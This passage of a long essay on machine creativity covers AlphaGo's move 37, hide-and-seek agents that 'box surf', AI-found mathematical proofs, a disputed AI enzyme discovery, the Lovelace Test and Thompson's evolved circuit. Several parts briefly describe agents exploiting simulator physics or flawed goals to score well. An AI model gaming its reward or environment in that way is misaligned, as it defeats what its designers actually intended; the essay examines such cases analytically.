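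On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. This move, called a shoulder hit, is standard, but players were taught to avoid it on the fifth line because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. One English-language commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and went on to lose the game.

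Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016) that Silver later looked up the policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. It was about one in ten thousand. Someone choosing at random from the roughly 325 empty points on the board would have been about thirty times as likely to play there.

The figure was an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it, although it is often quoted as a measure of how surprising the move was. It is good evidence that AlphaGo did not get the move by imitating people, because the part of the program that imitated people gave the move a very low probability. Like Deep Blue's programmers, AlphaGo's designers expected good moves but could not say which ones, and professional players' expectations proved the most mistaken.

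Those players also understood the move quickly. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to the earlier version, at first said that it was not a human move, then called it beautiful as he saw how the stone worked with the others. He could explain why the move was good, but no one could tell from the board how millions of parameters had come to favour it.

### The agents that surfed on boxes

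In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders and as many seekers, in a space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so the other team could not move it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of a game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

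The hiders received a reward of 1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Leaving the playing area carried a penalty, but touching a box or a ramp earned no reward. Training made actions that led to reward more likely in future games. Both teams learned at the same time, so each had to adapt as the other improved.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in over a ramp. After 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building anything.

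The researchers thought this would be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. It worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move the box with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built their shelter.

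Nobody could surf a real box this way. The paper's results present box surfing as one of six strategies that emerged from competition, and the researchers say that it surprised them. The discussion presents it as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", which the researchers would like to prevent. Both descriptions are accurate, because the reward expressed what the researchers wanted, that seekers should find hiders, and the error was in the simulated physics. Surfing is therefore an innovation by the standard of the game, where it works, and a software bug by the standard of the physical world, whereas the noon filling of the greenhouse tanks worked by both standards.

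Locking the boxes was less surprising. The hiders had already learned to lock ramps, and a researcher who had just watched the seekers surf could probably have predicted it.

### The proofs of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The solutions often went against the expectations of an entire field.

One of these problems came from quantum computing. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked in 2009 whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits after reading the string exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer needs. They expected the answer to be no and showed that this answer would follow from a conjecture about polynomials.

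The conjecture concerns the *influence* of a bit, which is the squared change in a polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is 0 or 1. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only on the half of inputs where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is the same. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial stays between 0 and 1 and its value varies reasonably across inputs, then at least one bit must have a fairly large influence. How large depends only on how much the value varies and on the polynomial's degree d, the greatest number of bits multiplied together in one term, not on the total number of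 bits.

If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can simulate it by reading the most influential bit, fixing that bit's value in the polynomial, and repeating. When no influential bit is left, the conjecture implies that the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate the probability of a yes. It needs more readings than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

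Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, built a research system around a model Anthropic has not released. According to PSI, the system had a complete proof during the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, accepted it. The company then set the system to work on related problems, and the system improved the result twice in the process. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a version in which some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

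The answer surprised hardly anyone, and Aaronson had predicted it. But the proof was clearly hard to anticipate. Specialists and graduate students had organised their research around finding one, and a proof announced in 2019 had turned out to be wrong. In August 2026 four researchers at Stanford, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, settled the question about quantum computers in a special case. The difficulty of the proof does not show that people could never have found it, and Aaronson thinks they very likely would have with some more years.

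The same four researchers read the full proof, and by 8 November they had written an exposition of it for other experts. They told the company that the proof extends several existing lines of work and brings them together "in a rather magical way". PSI credits ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others, so the proof combined partly familiar ideas in a new way. Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He trusted it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it.

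Sims's creatures could score well without walking, but a proof that Lean accepts does establish the theorem as stated. People still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. This check became the main difficulty with a proof that OpenAI announced in October 2026 about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force that grew out of a 1954 paper by Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model supplied one. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, about the mass of the theory's lightest particle, remained open.

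OpenAI asked outside experts to oversee the review and release of the result. Their duties included checking the proof, explaining it in readable form, tracing the earlier work it relied on and deciding how to release it, according to *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, had neither expected nor solicited the claim. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

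The formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because proving it would not have established that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The stated goal had a flaw, as Sims's had, but the machine's solution did not depend on that flaw.

The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes it hard to tell which parts of the solution were new. On 25 November, a month after OpenAI announced the proof, Douglas and colleagues were still planning meetings to help physicists understand it.

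A specialist can also verify a proof without understanding how anyone would have thought of it. Henry Yuen had studied how the chance of winning a game falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies at once. An OpenAI proof started where his own paper had stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen guesses that he might check the calculations in an afternoon and still not see why the approach "would've made sense in the first place". OpenAI had released a document with the model's reasoning, but he found only a leap of intuition at the crucial point.

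On 20 November, news came that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann had thought it very probably true, so the surprise was again the proof and its date. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure, since AI had already proved a partial result. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take a little under seven months to read at one line a second without a break.

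Four days later OpenAI announced a result whose content was itself a shock. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and computer scientists have looked for the smallest possible exponent ever since. OpenAI had shown in October that an exponent of 9/4 is enough, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Constant factors aside, multiplying two tables with a thousand rows each would take about 5.6 million steps, compared with a billion by the school method and a million if the exponent were 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident the exponent was 2, which he doubted without having a strong argument against it. He was more astonished that anyone could prove the exponent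 is above 2 at all. He had never expected this to be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

Experts in matrix multiplication were wrong about both the answer and how hard it would be to prove, whereas experts on the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had the right answer and lacked only a proof.

### The disputed enzyme

A machine's finding can also surprise its builders but not other people. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running on its model Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them spotted a pattern of repeats in the DNA "by eye", which presumably means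 that it noticed the repeats in the sequence without running a program to look for them.

The repeats resemble CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists turned into the main tool for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that CRISPR was also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Anthropic had set up its biology group that spring to look for families of proteins that nobody had characterised. It hoped for a discovery of roughly this kind but could not have known which one it would get. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, so this case is the least understood of those described here.

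Anthropic said that its scientists had given Claude only high-level direction. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, questioned this claim. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had also shared its unpublished research with Claude while using it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

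In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the announcement understated how much people had guided the search.

The overlap alone does not settle the matter, because two groups that search similar data for strange repeats may well find the same ones, and scientists often make the same discovery independently. A full record of the instructions that people gave the agents before and during the search would help. "High-level direction" could mean an instruction to look for any unknown family of enzymes, or a hint to look at this type of enzyme near repeated DNA. If it was the hint, the scientists had already foreseen the kind of solution, and the agents only filled in the details.

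The finding could still be an innovation in the sense used here, even though the Copenhagen team made it first, because an innovation only has to be new to the designers. But if the agents got the idea from a person who already had it, it was not new to the designers either.

### What was unforeseen in each case

In the table below, an unexpected answer to a mathematical question counts as an unexpected kind of solution, while an unexpected proof of the expected answer counts only as an unexpected solution. Some of the entries are debatable. Box surfing is listed among the unexpected kinds because the flaw it depended on was in the simulated physics, not in the goal. Move 37 would belong there too if a shoulder hit on the fifth line was a new type of move rather than an unusual instance of an old one.

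| What was unforeseen | Case | What people expected | What the machine produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the stated goal | Sims's creatures (1994) | Limbs or snake-like motion | Tall bodies that fell over |
| A flaw in the stated goal | Krcah's jumpers | Jumping | Towers, then somersaulting poles |
| The kind of solution | Six-legged robot | No gait without foot contact | Walking on its elbows |
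| The kind of solution | Trail-following organisms | One step too many at the end | A step counter |
| The kind of solution | Box surfing (2019) | Nothing new after the hiders locked the ramps | Seekers riding on boxes |
| The kind of solution | Matrix multiplication (2026) | In many experts' view, an exponent of 2 | A proof that it is 9/4 |
| The solution only | Locking all the boxes (2019) | Nothing new after the hiders locked the ramps | The old defence, applied to boxes |
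| The solution only | Move 37 (2016) | A more conventional move | A shoulder hit on the fifth line |
| The solution only | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (2026) | That it was true | A proof on the third day |
| The solution only | Riemann hypothesis (2026) | That it was true | A proof of 17.4 million lines |
| The solution only | Yang–Mills existence (2026) | No such claim yet | A proof that also passed stronger tests |
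| The solution only, if the hints were general | CRISPR-like enzymes (2026) | Some unknown family of proteins | Enzymes that a Copenhagen team already knew |

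## The Lovelace Test: explaining a solution after it appears

Researchers who are surprised by a machine can often explain its solution soon afterwards, as the grower could after studying her temperatures for an hour. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and David Ferrucci of IBM proposed judging a machine by whether its designer can give such an explanation, rather than by whether it surprises people. They named this the *Lovelace Test* because, as they read her, Lovelace thought we should believe a computer has a mind only if it originates things.

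### Why surprise seemed too weak

In their 2001 paper, Bringsjord and his co-authors call Turing's answer to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. They agree that computers do things nobody intended, but attribute this to people who are not clever or careful enough and to rare hardware errors.

Bringsjord and his co-authors give the example of a robot that assembles Toyota Camrys, in a passage that the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes at length. Because of a bug or a hardware fault, the robot fastens a spare tyre to the bumper instead of leaving it for the boot. Some designers see the result and think it a glorious first step towards a car that is half saloon and half sport utility vehicle. Bringsjord and his co-authors say that nobody would credit the robot with originating a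 new car.

That seems right, but partly because nothing in the robot selected the new position for its merit, which the designers noticed afterwards. The grower's program, by contrast, kept the noon filling because it burned less fuel than anything else the program had tried. So the Camry example shows that a useful accident does not make a machine an originator, but it leaves open whether a machine that selects results for their merit is one.

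Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, describes a surprising result that involved no malfunction. Programmers evolved strategies to keep a swarm of simulated creatures, called dweebs, alive as long as possible while bullies chased them. In the winning strategy, one dweeb sacrificed itself by leading the bullies in circles while the others stayed in a corner. The code contained no instruction to sacrifice a dweeb, and the programmers were completely surprised. They nevertheless say the program did not pass the Lovelace Test, because they had told the computer to sort through millions of strategies and keep the best, and it did.

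According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, origination may not be as rare as this suggests. People originate something in almost every conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. Language models now do this routinely. To deny that computers originate anything, Bringsjord and his colleagues need a more demanding sense of the word, which they try to supply with the conditions of their test.

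### The conditions

Let A be an artificial agent, H its human designer and o something A produces. A passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

1. A outputs o.
2. A's outputting o results from processes that A can repeat, and is not a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone else with the same knowledge and resources can explain how A produced o.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a version of condition 3 that also specifies what H may use in the explanation, namely A's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions. Roughly, these are the arrangement of the system's parts, the facts and rules stored in it, and the basic operations it performs.

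Condition 1 is easy to meet, since o could be anything. But in practice Bringsjord wants more than a single odd output. In an interview in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he describes a machine that keeps producing works that "irresistibly imply" a highly creative agent.

Condition 2 excludes a failing memory chip but not a mistake in the software, because faulty code gives the same result every time it runs. A software bug fails condition 3 instead, once a programmer finds the faulty line and can explain the result. The seekers that surfed on boxes passed condition 2 because they could repeat the trick, but failed condition 3 because their designers could trace it to a flaw in the simulated physics.

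Condition 3 covers anyone who shares H's knowledge, so a machine can't pass merely because its designer has died or forgotten how it works. In Abramson's example, a composer automates her own symphonies and dies without revealing how. Her machine fails, since anybody with her knowledge could explain the music. The grower's program also fails. She can explain that it scores every timetable by the fuel burned, and that filling the tanks at noon burned the least fuel because her equations let water store heat.

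### BRUTUS

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had themselves built a program that looked creative, called BRUTUS, which writes short stories about betrayal. They published a book about it in 2000. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa reprints one of the program's stories in his review of the book, *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (de Sousa, 2000). In the story, a doctoral student called Dave Striver needs three signatures to pass his dissertation defence. Professor Hart has read the dissertation, called it first-rate and promised to sign. At the defence the other two examiners sign, but Hart sits motionless. Afterwards he sits alone in his office, saddened by Dave's failure, and tries to think of ways to help him.

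The builders can explain where details like the last one, which looks like an insight into self-deception, come from. They had defined betrayal by necessary and sufficient conditions on what two people do, want and believe. BRUTUS first fills those two roles with characters and adds a setting. It then works out a plot by applying rules to the characters. One rule is that if the chairman of a committee has asked a member to sign a candidate's thesis and the request is still pending, the member answers and signs. A story grammar then determines what type of sentence comes where. Finally, the program chooses the words, using stored knowledge about how to evoke images and make readers think of the characters as conscious.

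BRUTUS therefore meets the first two conditions and fails the third. It outputs stories and can produce a different one every few seconds, but its builders can explain them from its architecture, stored knowledge and functions. Readers' reactions to the stories don't affect this result. Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007) reports that one story fooled a British book agent in an informal experiment by the *Sunday Times*. Bringsjord told the magazine that BRUTUS exposes the limitations of computers rather than demonstrating their creative powers.

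The program's failure is weak evidence about the limits of computers in general, because its builders chose methods they could follow. They used only logic, with no neural networks. They wrote that if a detective robot ran on a neural network, its success would be "impenetrable" and would teach nobody how detectives think. This choice makes sense for people who want to understand storytelling, but it guarantees that the program fails condition 3. De Sousa remarks that the builders may seem to have rigged the test against their own program.

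### Surprise and reconstruction compared

BRUTUS and the dweebs both fail the Lovelace Test, although only the dweebs surprised their programmers. Designers' surprise at a solution is separate from their ability to reconstruct it, and all four combinations occur.

| | Designers can explain the output afterwards | Designers cannot explain it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Output surprised them** | The dweeb that sacrificed itself | AlphaGo's move 37, traced to its trained parameters |
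| **Output did not surprise them** | A BRUTUS story about betrayal | A car that keeps to its lane by means of a neural network |

In his 1951 broadcast, Turing was inclined to give a machine credit for anything interesting that people had not anticipated, which would include the sacrifice. Under the Lovelace Test, the sacrifice gets no credit, while the car in its lane at least meets condition 3. Oddly, the car does exactly what its makers wanted and expected, yet it comes closer to passing than a program that found a strategy none of its makers had thought of.

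Move 37 is in the right-hand column of the table only because nobody could explain, in terms a person can follow, what in the trained parameters led AlphaGo to choose it. It could also go in the other column, because professional players soon explained why the stone was well placed, and AlphaGo's developers could in principle list every calculation behind the move.

### Replay, checking and intelligible accounts

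People use the word "reconstruction" for at least three activities. *Replaying* means running the computation again with the same inputs and recording each step. *Checking* means establishing that the solution is correct. *Giving an intelligible account* means explaining to a person why the machine reached this solution and not another, in few enough steps to follow. Whether a machine passes the Lovelace Test depends on which of these activities condition 3 refers to.

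If a replay is enough to explain an output, conditions 2 and 3 nearly contradict each other, and no ordinary program can pass. Condition 2 requires a process that the machine can repeat, and a designer who can repeat the process can also record every step by which A produced o. This is also true of learning machines, if the designer keeps the training data and a record of any random choices.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports a criticism of this type in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*. The criticism holds that the conditions set no deadline, and that anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given "sufficient time". It also claims that the same objection applies to learning systems, because the designer can deduce what data the machine would have needed to produce the output.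 The point about time is correct for replays. The point about data is not enough, since somebody who knows which books a novelist has read still can't explain how she came to write a particular page.

Checking a solution doesn't explain how the machine arrived at it, so a certificate from Lean has no bearing on condition 3. Yuen expected to be able to check OpenAI's proof about entangled games in an afternoon without seeing why anyone would have tried that approach. Conversely, a programmer in 1990 could have written one line of code that printed "The Riemann hypothesis is true" and explained the output perfectly, though nobody at the time could have checked whether the statement was true.

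The grower had an intelligible account. Her program kept whichever timetable burned the least fuel, so once she knew why the noon filling saved fuel, she also knew why the program had kept it. Fan Hui's explanation of why move 37 was good does not explain why AlphaGo chose it, since the program had not reached the move by his reasoning.

AlphaGo's networks are *opaque*, meaning that people can inspect their workings but do not understand them. If condition 3 requires an intelligible account, any opaque network may meet it with every output. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a cat would qualify as easily as one that proves a theorem. The next section discusses the factual question of how opaque today's networks are.

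The test is therefore impossible to pass on one reading and rather easy on another. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) takes the lenient view of systems such as GPT-3, a language model of that year. It argues that they come closer to passing because no expert is responsible for what they produce, as one was for BRUTUS's output. But it would also require the machine to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the work as its own, which doesn't help much, since a designer can easily program a machine to print such a claim.

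### Bringsjord on neural networks

Bringsjord seems to have an intelligible account in mind. In the 2020 interview, he compares a machine that passes the test to the novelist John Updike, and says neuroscientists have no idea how Updike's brain produced a page of *The Witches of Eastwick*. They do know a good deal about neurons, so he evidently doesn't accept general knowledge of a mechanism as an explanation of what it produced.

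Neural networks should do well by this standard. In the second part of the interview, Mind Matters quotes Bringsjord as conceding that they are black boxes and so "satisfy one of the criteria". He argues that this doesn't matter because people already know the function a network is learning to compute. Keeping a car in its lane is easy to define, and so is perfect play in Go, which a simple search algorithm would achieve given enough time. He therefore dismisses AlphaGo, however mysterious its moves look.

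None of the three conditions concerns how simple the task is. Bringsjord has in effect added a fourth, and it excludes too much. A simple algorithm can also find any proof that Lean will accept, by generating every possible text in order of length and having Lean check each one. This would take absurdly long, but so would playing perfect Go by exhaustive search. By the same reasoning, no human or machine would ever deserve credit for originality in proving a theorem. Yet in their own book, Bringsjord and Ferrucci call non-Euclidean geometry "utterly and completely new". They could answer that the originality lay in taking the strange axioms seriously and not in deriving theorems from them, but then the simplicity of the search would no longer determine whether a result is original.

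Bringsjord says a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, once he had verified that nobody had stored it, or passages of it, in the machine beforehand. His reason is that people have no algorithm for writing sentences like Flannery O'Connor's. But if a computer did write such a novel, its program would be an algorithm for doing so. If people didn't understand that program, the novel's significance would again depend entirely on their lack of an intelligible account.

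He also recognises a lesser grade of creativity, which he names after MacGyver, the television hero who improvises tools from whatever is at hand. A machine would show it by putting something people made for one purpose to a completely different use. Bringsjord knew of no cases. The box-surfing seekers, which OpenAI had described the year before, look like an example, since they used building material as a vehicle. He would presumably still rank them well below origination, as he does all problem-solving.

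### Creativity beyond computation

These verdicts reflect a view about people. Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote that they "cheerfully operate under the belief" that human literary creativity is beyond computation. De Sousa reconstructs one of their arguments this way: a genuine machine only carries out algorithms, algorithms produce nothing new, and whatever is creative must produce something new, so no machine is creative. He objects to the premise that algorithms produce nothing new. If that were true because a deduction's conclusion is already contained in its premises, he argues, mathematicians would know nothing that other people don't.

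Neural networks make no difference to Bringsjord and Ferrucci's argument, because a conventional computer can carry out anything a neural network does. De Sousa uses the same equivalence to argue that conventional computers can be creative, since people are creative and their brains are neural networks. His argument works only if a brain is equivalent to such a network, which Bringsjord and Ferrucci would deny, so neither side can use the equivalence between networks and computers to convince the other.

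If creativity is beyond computation, a machine that passed the Lovelace Test would need a very strong kind of autonomy. It would have to be independent of its programmers, its program and the ordinary chain of causes that produces its outputs. Its output could not result from a hardware fault, and would have to come from something other than its architecture, stored knowledge and basic operations. A computer that only executes a program has no such source. Bringsjord and Ferrucci concede that "raw origination" of this kind "may well be impossible".

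Minimal autonomy, as defined at the start, means only independence from the designers. A machine might have it even if all its outputs follow from its own workings. Failing the strictest form of the Lovelace Test therefore doesn't show that a machine lacks minimal autonomy.

### Whether the test rewards ignorance

De Sousa suggests that BRUTUS may fail to count as creative only because "we see too well" how it works. He thinks readers would find it harder to stay sceptical if its builders greatly enlarged its knowledge, and that the key to creativity might be "the right kind of ignorance" in the face of complexity. His remark predates the test but points to an awkward feature of it. For an hour, the grower could not explain the noon filling. If the test made no allowance for study, her program would have passed before she studied the temperatures and failed afterwards, although the program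 had not changed.

The clause about H's knowledge and resources prevents a machine from passing just because H is lazy or forgetful, but a machine can still pass because the whole team is ignorant of how it works. Suppose two companies build identical machines, and only one company has good tools for examining what goes on inside. The machine could fail at that company and pass at the other. Turing's teacher, who is largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, could likewise make the pupil fail by studying it more closely.

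Bringsjord himself offers the best reply. He told Mind Matters that machine learning had made an update necessary, and that he would now appeal more rigorously to an *ideal observer*, who has "total command of everything that's gone into this system". No actual developer needs this knowledge. If even the ideal observer does not know how the works came about, Bringsjord says, the machine is truly astonishing.

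With an ideal observer, the test's result no longer depends on who built the machine or how hard they looked. It is less clear what total command includes. An observer who could follow any computation to its end and grasp all of it at once would understand every program, so no program would pass. But an observer who merely had all the code, data and parameters might be as baffled as the developers are.

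One could avoid both results by asking whether a short, intelligible account of the output exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The test would then depend on the system rather than the people around it, much as Bedau's weak emergence depends on whether a derivation without simulation exists. This version seems the most defensible, but it is hard to apply because failing to find an account is poor evidence that none exists.

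Even so, the lack of an explanation would not make the machine the originator of its solution. Suppose a program answers every question by looking it up in a huge table that someone filled with random words. There may be no short explanation of why it gives one answer rather than another, except that chance put that answer in the table, but nobody would call the answers the program's own for that reason.

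Explaining how someone produced a work also does not take away their credit for it. If neuroscientists one day explained how Updike's brain produced his page, he would still have written it. A teacher who understands every line of a pupil's new proof does not become its author, even if she taught the pupil all the mathematics in it. She can explain the proof because the pupil has shown it to her. The grower's reconstruction likewise relied on the program's output, from which she learned what water tanks could do for her greenhouse.

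This affects whether we can infer that designers did not put a solution there from the fact that they did not anticipate it. A solution can be attributed to the designers if a reconstruction traces it to a choice they made with that solution, or its kind, in mind. BRUTUS's builders wrote rules for betrayal to get stories of betrayal. The grower put the tanks in her simulation because cold water chills the roots. Both could explain their program's output, but only BRUTUS's builders had that kind of output in mind when they made the choices that explain it.

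### Lovelace 2.0

In 2014, Riedl kept the name of the test but replaced the condition that had caused the trouble. In his *Lovelace 2.0 Test*, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and any set of constraints that can be expressed in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is of the right type and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The result doesn't have to be beautiful or better than an unskilled amateur's work.

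The test also yields a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint, then sets a new challenge with two, and so on until the machine fails. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula averages the number of the first failed challenge, which is one higher. If a machine first fails at the fourth challenge with one evaluator, the sixth with another and the eighth with a third, the formula gives 6, though the machine passed 5 on average. The slip doesn't affect comparisons between machines, the score's main use. Riedl's paper sets no threshold above which a machine counts as intelligent.

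In 2014 no story generator could pass, because most needed people to describe the world of the story in advance. BRUTUS would have failed as soon as an evaluator asked for a talking cat. Today's language models can write the story in Riedl's example in seconds. The test measured an ability that machines then lacked, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as an explanation.

Because the evaluator invents the constraints after the designers have finished, the designers cannot store the answer in advance. Riedl also wants sceptical evaluators who try to set tasks the machine will fail, so a success should surprise them. Passing under these conditions is good evidence that nobody wrote the story beforehand. But the result no longer depends on whether the designers can explain the machine's stories. Nor does it depend on whether the machine found a plot through its own search or took it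 from a writer in its training data. Later uses of the name are even further from Bringsjord's concern. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) is about whether people can recognise AI-generated art and whether they value it.

Lovelace 2.0 also would not distinguish the greenhouse timetable that contained a new idea from an ordinary one. Suppose an evaluator asked for a heating timetable that keeps the plants from freezing and burns less fuel than last year's. The timetable that filled the tanks at noon would meet both constraints, but so might one that started the heaters half an hour later. The two would get the same mark, although only the noon timetable contained an idea the grower had never had.

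## How far machine solutions can be reconstructed in practice

Whether a machine passes the Lovelace Test depends on how much its designers can explain, which varies greatly between machines. The grower needed only an hour with her temperatures to find an explanation. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a much harder case, in which a circuit did its job perfectly but Thompson could explain only part of how it worked.

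### Thompson's circuit

Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can time the incoming wave. Thompson's circuit had to fit in 100 cells, a 10 by 10 square in the corner of a chip that software can rewire, with no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task could not be done under these limits. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the tones lasts tens or hundreds of thousands of times as long.

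Thompson left the design to an evolutionary program like the one that produced Sims's falling creatures. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. None of the first 50 circuits could tell the two frequencies apart. Halfway through the run, the traces on Thompson's oscilloscope "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output was switching cleanly between 5 volts and 0.

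Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path of wires that led to the output and deleted the rest, about half the circuit, from his diagram. Next, a program held cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. In the end, 32 cells could not be fixed this way. Some of them were cells that Thompson had deleted because they had no path to the output. One passed its result to no other cell, yet fixing its value severely impaired the circuit's performance.

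Thompson thought these cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, possibly through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He was more confident that the circuit measured time by the physical behaviour of its components, since it had no other way to do so. That behaviour depends on temperature and, as he expected, warming the chip with a light bulb or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. He could say which cells mattered and what they must be using to keep time, but not how 32 of them together measured the length of a wave.

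Even replaying this circuit is difficult. When Thompson loaded the best string from the final population onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, though another string from that population was almost perfect there. The 1,800 bits do not fully determine what the circuit does, so an exact replay needs the same part of the same chip at about the same temperature.

Thompson has a good explanation of why evolved circuits are hard to understand. Engineers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeatedly combine them into larger parts. They do this to make design manageable, but it also lets them explain the finished product. Thompson's program scored circuits only on their output, so nothing in it favored keeping the parts separate. But his oscilloscope was attached only to the output, so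 he had to infer what was happening inside, and some of the mystery may have been due to his instruments.

### Chip designers who do without an explanation

Commercial chip designers also use software whose choices they cannot explain. *Autonomous Tools and Design* (Seidel, Berente and colleagues) mentions tools that decide where to place components on a chip. *The unknowability of autonomous tools and the liminal experience of their use* (Zhang, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) examines how designers at one of the world's largest semiconductor manufacturers work with such tools. It compares traditional tools, where a designer knows what output a given input will produce, with tools that learn and take new actions by themselves and continually surprise their users.

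Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can know, before or after using a tool from the second family, how its outputs depend on its inputs. The designers still moved a design forward, along several paths at once. The researchers call this way of working "liminal" because the design was always still emerging and the designers' dealings with the tool remained ambiguous. Seidel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, add that designers now have to learn to guide their tools as well as understand the chip they want.

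An exploratory study of one company cannot support the word "unknowable". The study is good evidence that these designers did not know why their tools produced the results they did. But the designers only used the tools, and the Lovelace Test is about the people who wrote them. The designers may also have had little reason to find out. A chip designer can check that a layout works without knowing why the software produced it, and an investigation like Thompson's would take time that a manufacturer could spend on the next chip.

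### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

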